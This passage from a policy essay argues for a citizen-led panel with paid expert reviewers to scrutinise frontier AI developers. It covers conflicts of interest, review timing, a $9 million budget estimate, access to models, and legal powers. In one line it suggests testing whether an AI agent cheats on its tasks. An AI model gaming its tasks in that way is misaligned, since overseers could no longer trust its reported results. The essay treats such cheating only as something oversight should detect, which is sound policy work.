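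Excluding everyone with a past connection to AI companies could leave a panel with inexperienced reviewers. It would be better to exclude people with current shareholdings, contracts or consulting work with the companies under review, and to publish reviewers' earlier jobs. Some reviewers could also come from outside AI. A statistician can tell whether a survey is too small, and a computer security auditor can test whether a monitoring system works.

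Steady funding would especially help the panel recruit and keep experts. People are more likely to leave an AI developer for a permanent post than for a four-month contract, and EEG's scientists gained much of their influence by staying for decades. The panel could also pay to train people, although they would take some years to become useful and a developer might then hire them.

### Reviewing models that change every few weeks

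Sweden took from 2011 to 2022 to decide on SKB's application. A developer with a new model every two months would release about 65 in that time. Even METR's lightweight review of one section of Anthropic's risk report came out about three months after the period it covered.

A standing panel could keep up with new models by concentrating on the developer's monitoring and its methods of testing for dangerous behaviour, which are not redesigned for each release. Reviewers could spend several months examining these methods. For each new model, they would then check what had changed and which earlier findings still held, which might take two or three weeks if the developer supplied an accurate list of changes.

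The shortcut has a drawback. Kalkar and colleagues argue that reviewers should reassess a finding whenever the developer deploys an updated version, because a small change can affect how a model behaves. Five people could not repeat every test for every release, so they would have to focus on the most dangerous uses and state which parts of the new model they had not examined. A second bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months, which would at least let a panel plan its work in advance.

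The lay members would need their own timetable, because citizens with jobs cannot read a long risk report every few weeks. A panel that required this would soon consist of retired people and enthusiasts. The members could instead meet four times a year to choose questions and hear results, with a smaller group on call for urgent releases.

### What a panel would cost

Suppose that 20 citizens oversee a secretariat of five expert reviewers, who can also commission outside tests. The prices below are assumptions.

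| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 5 at $450,000 each, including benefits and overheads | $2.25 million |
| Lay members | 20 people, 25 days each, at $500 a day | $0.25 million |
| Office, lawyers and security | Lump sum | $0.75 million |
| Use of AI models and other computing | $2,500 per reviewer per day, for 220 days | $2.75 million |
| Outside tests | 6 at $500,000 each | $3 million |
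| Total | | $9 million |

California's scheme offers a rough check on the cost of a reviewer. If we divide TURN's awards by its 17 lawyers and analysts, and by about four and a quarter years, we get:

$24.8 million ÷ 17 ÷ 4.25 ≈ $340,000 per person per year

This figure includes overheads and probably some outside experts. AI specialists can earn more at an AI developer than utility lawyers can at most firms, so $450,000 seems reasonable but may be too low to attract the best candidates.

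EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives a figure to compare the total with. Run-rate revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current pace. If Anthropic alone paid for the panel, its share would be:

$9 million ÷ $81,000 million ≈ 0.00011, or about 0.011 per cent

A more cautious calculation uses money already earned. Anthropic told investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). Four such quarters would total $67.2 billion, and the panel would cost about 0.013 per cent of that.

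The computing estimate is the shakiest, since reviewers may have to run a model thousands of times to catch rare behaviour. If computing cost ten times as much, that item would rise to $27.5 million and the total to $33.75 million:

$33.75 million ÷ $81,000 million ≈ 0.00042, or about 0.042 per cent

Anthropic could still afford this easily. But computing would then make up about four fifths of the budget, and the panel would be tempted to accept free computing from developers, as METR does. A developer that supplied most of what the panel needed could pressure the panel without cutting its grant. A law could prevent this by requiring developers to provide a fixed amount of computing to any approved reviewer.

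### The case for a panel

METR, Apollo Research and the other current evaluators answer to donors, boards, clients or governments. A citizens' panel could hire its reviewers, question them in public and replace them if they grew too close to the industry. Sceptics can fairly object that 20 people chosen by lot answer to nobody, and that most citizens would never hear of them. To meet this criticism, a panel would have to publish its work and renew its membership regularly. Elected politicians could appoint the members instead, but AI policy is already a partisan subject in some countries, and the panel might become one too.

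A panel could also ask questions developers would not choose. Kalkar and colleagues complain that most current American laws and bills focus on catastrophes. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Citizens might care more about a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits. They might also ask whether a developer should be automating its own research. Oskarshamn's safety group put similarly basic questions to SKB.

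Without expert guidance, a panel might spend all its money on risks in the news and neglect rare disasters that are hard to picture. It could guard against this by setting aside part of its budget for the risks its reviewers consider most serious and letting the citizens decide on the rest, even though that would give the reviewers some power over the agenda.

### The case against

The panel's work would partly overlap with that of METR, government testers and the promised auditors, but duplication is the easiest objection to answer. A funder can refuse to pay for repeated work, as in California. Some repetition is useful while test methods are immature, since two teams may find different faults in the same model. The panel should still read what others have done before it commissions anything.

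Leaks are a more serious worry. A small public body will rarely have security as good as a leading developer's, but reviewers can work on the developer's premises and leave the documents there. There may be a few secrets, such as how to get a model to help with a weapon, that the lay members should never see. The panel can still ask whether the developer has fixed the fault and have a reviewer with security clearance check the answer.

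Critics say another Californian scheme, which pays groups to challenge insurance rates, rewards delay. One group, Consumer Watchdog, received about 97 per cent of the fees in 2025, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). A fixed yearly budget would give an AI panel no financial reason to prolong a review. A panel without the power to stop a release couldn't hold one up, although a developer might choose to wait for its opinion. If lawmakers gave the panel that power, they would also need to set a deadline for its reviews.

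The objection most likely to prove right is that the panel would have only token influence. Developers could meet the panel, answer its easier questions and mention it in their publicity, but still release their models on the dates they had already chosen. The panel would then be in much the same position as the committee at Bure. Sweden's environmental groups achieved more without a veto, but they had a court to hear them. An AI panel without a similar forum would probably achieve much less, however good its reviewers were.

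Finally, a government might get more safety for its money by paying for a better regulator. According to the Cato Institute, a bill that would set up licensed verifiers would also raise CAISI's budget to $100 million a year. Adding the panel's $9 million would increase that budget by 9 per cent and might pay for several more technical teams.

One reply is that a regulator can be too close to the industry or the government of the day, and a small outside body can make it explain its decisions. A larger budget also wouldn't by itself give CAISI the power to require testing, since it tests models through voluntary agreements, as Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes. Still, a country with neither a capable regulator nor a lay panel should build the regulator first, because citizens can question a regulator's review of an AI model but can't easily replace it. Once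 there is a regulator, the panel is cheap enough that the two need not compete for money.

### Where money is not enough

Some of these difficulties would disappear with a sufficient budget, while others require a change in the law.

| Difficulty | What money can do | What needs a law |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens lack time and training | Pay for working days, courses and staff | Perhaps a right to leave from work |
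| Experts have ties to developers | Offer secure jobs and train newcomers | Penalties for hiding shares or contracts |
| Testing models already on sale | Pay for computing and outside laboratories | Protection if a developer closes the testers' accounts |
| Seeing unreleased models and internal records | Pay for secure premises | A right of access, and someone to settle disputes |
| Developers ignore the findings | Publicise them | A duty to reply, or a decision-maker that must consider them |
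| Funding may stop | Build up a reserve | A compulsory levy set for several years |

A panel could therefore start before any new law is passed, using a grant and models that anyone can buy. It could test, for example, how a chatbot answers people in distress or whether an agent cheats on its tasks. These tests would be useful, but the panel could say much less about monitoring inside the company.

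The most direct way to get the remaining evidence may be through the European Union. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, welcomed rules that would let the European Commission examine general-purpose models with the same levels of access as a provider's own employees. Citizens would not have these powers, but a lay panel could send the Commission questions and ask it to examine a particular safeguard, and the Commission could publish as much of the answer as security allowed. The panel would then need money mainly for people who knew what to ask and could judge the answers.
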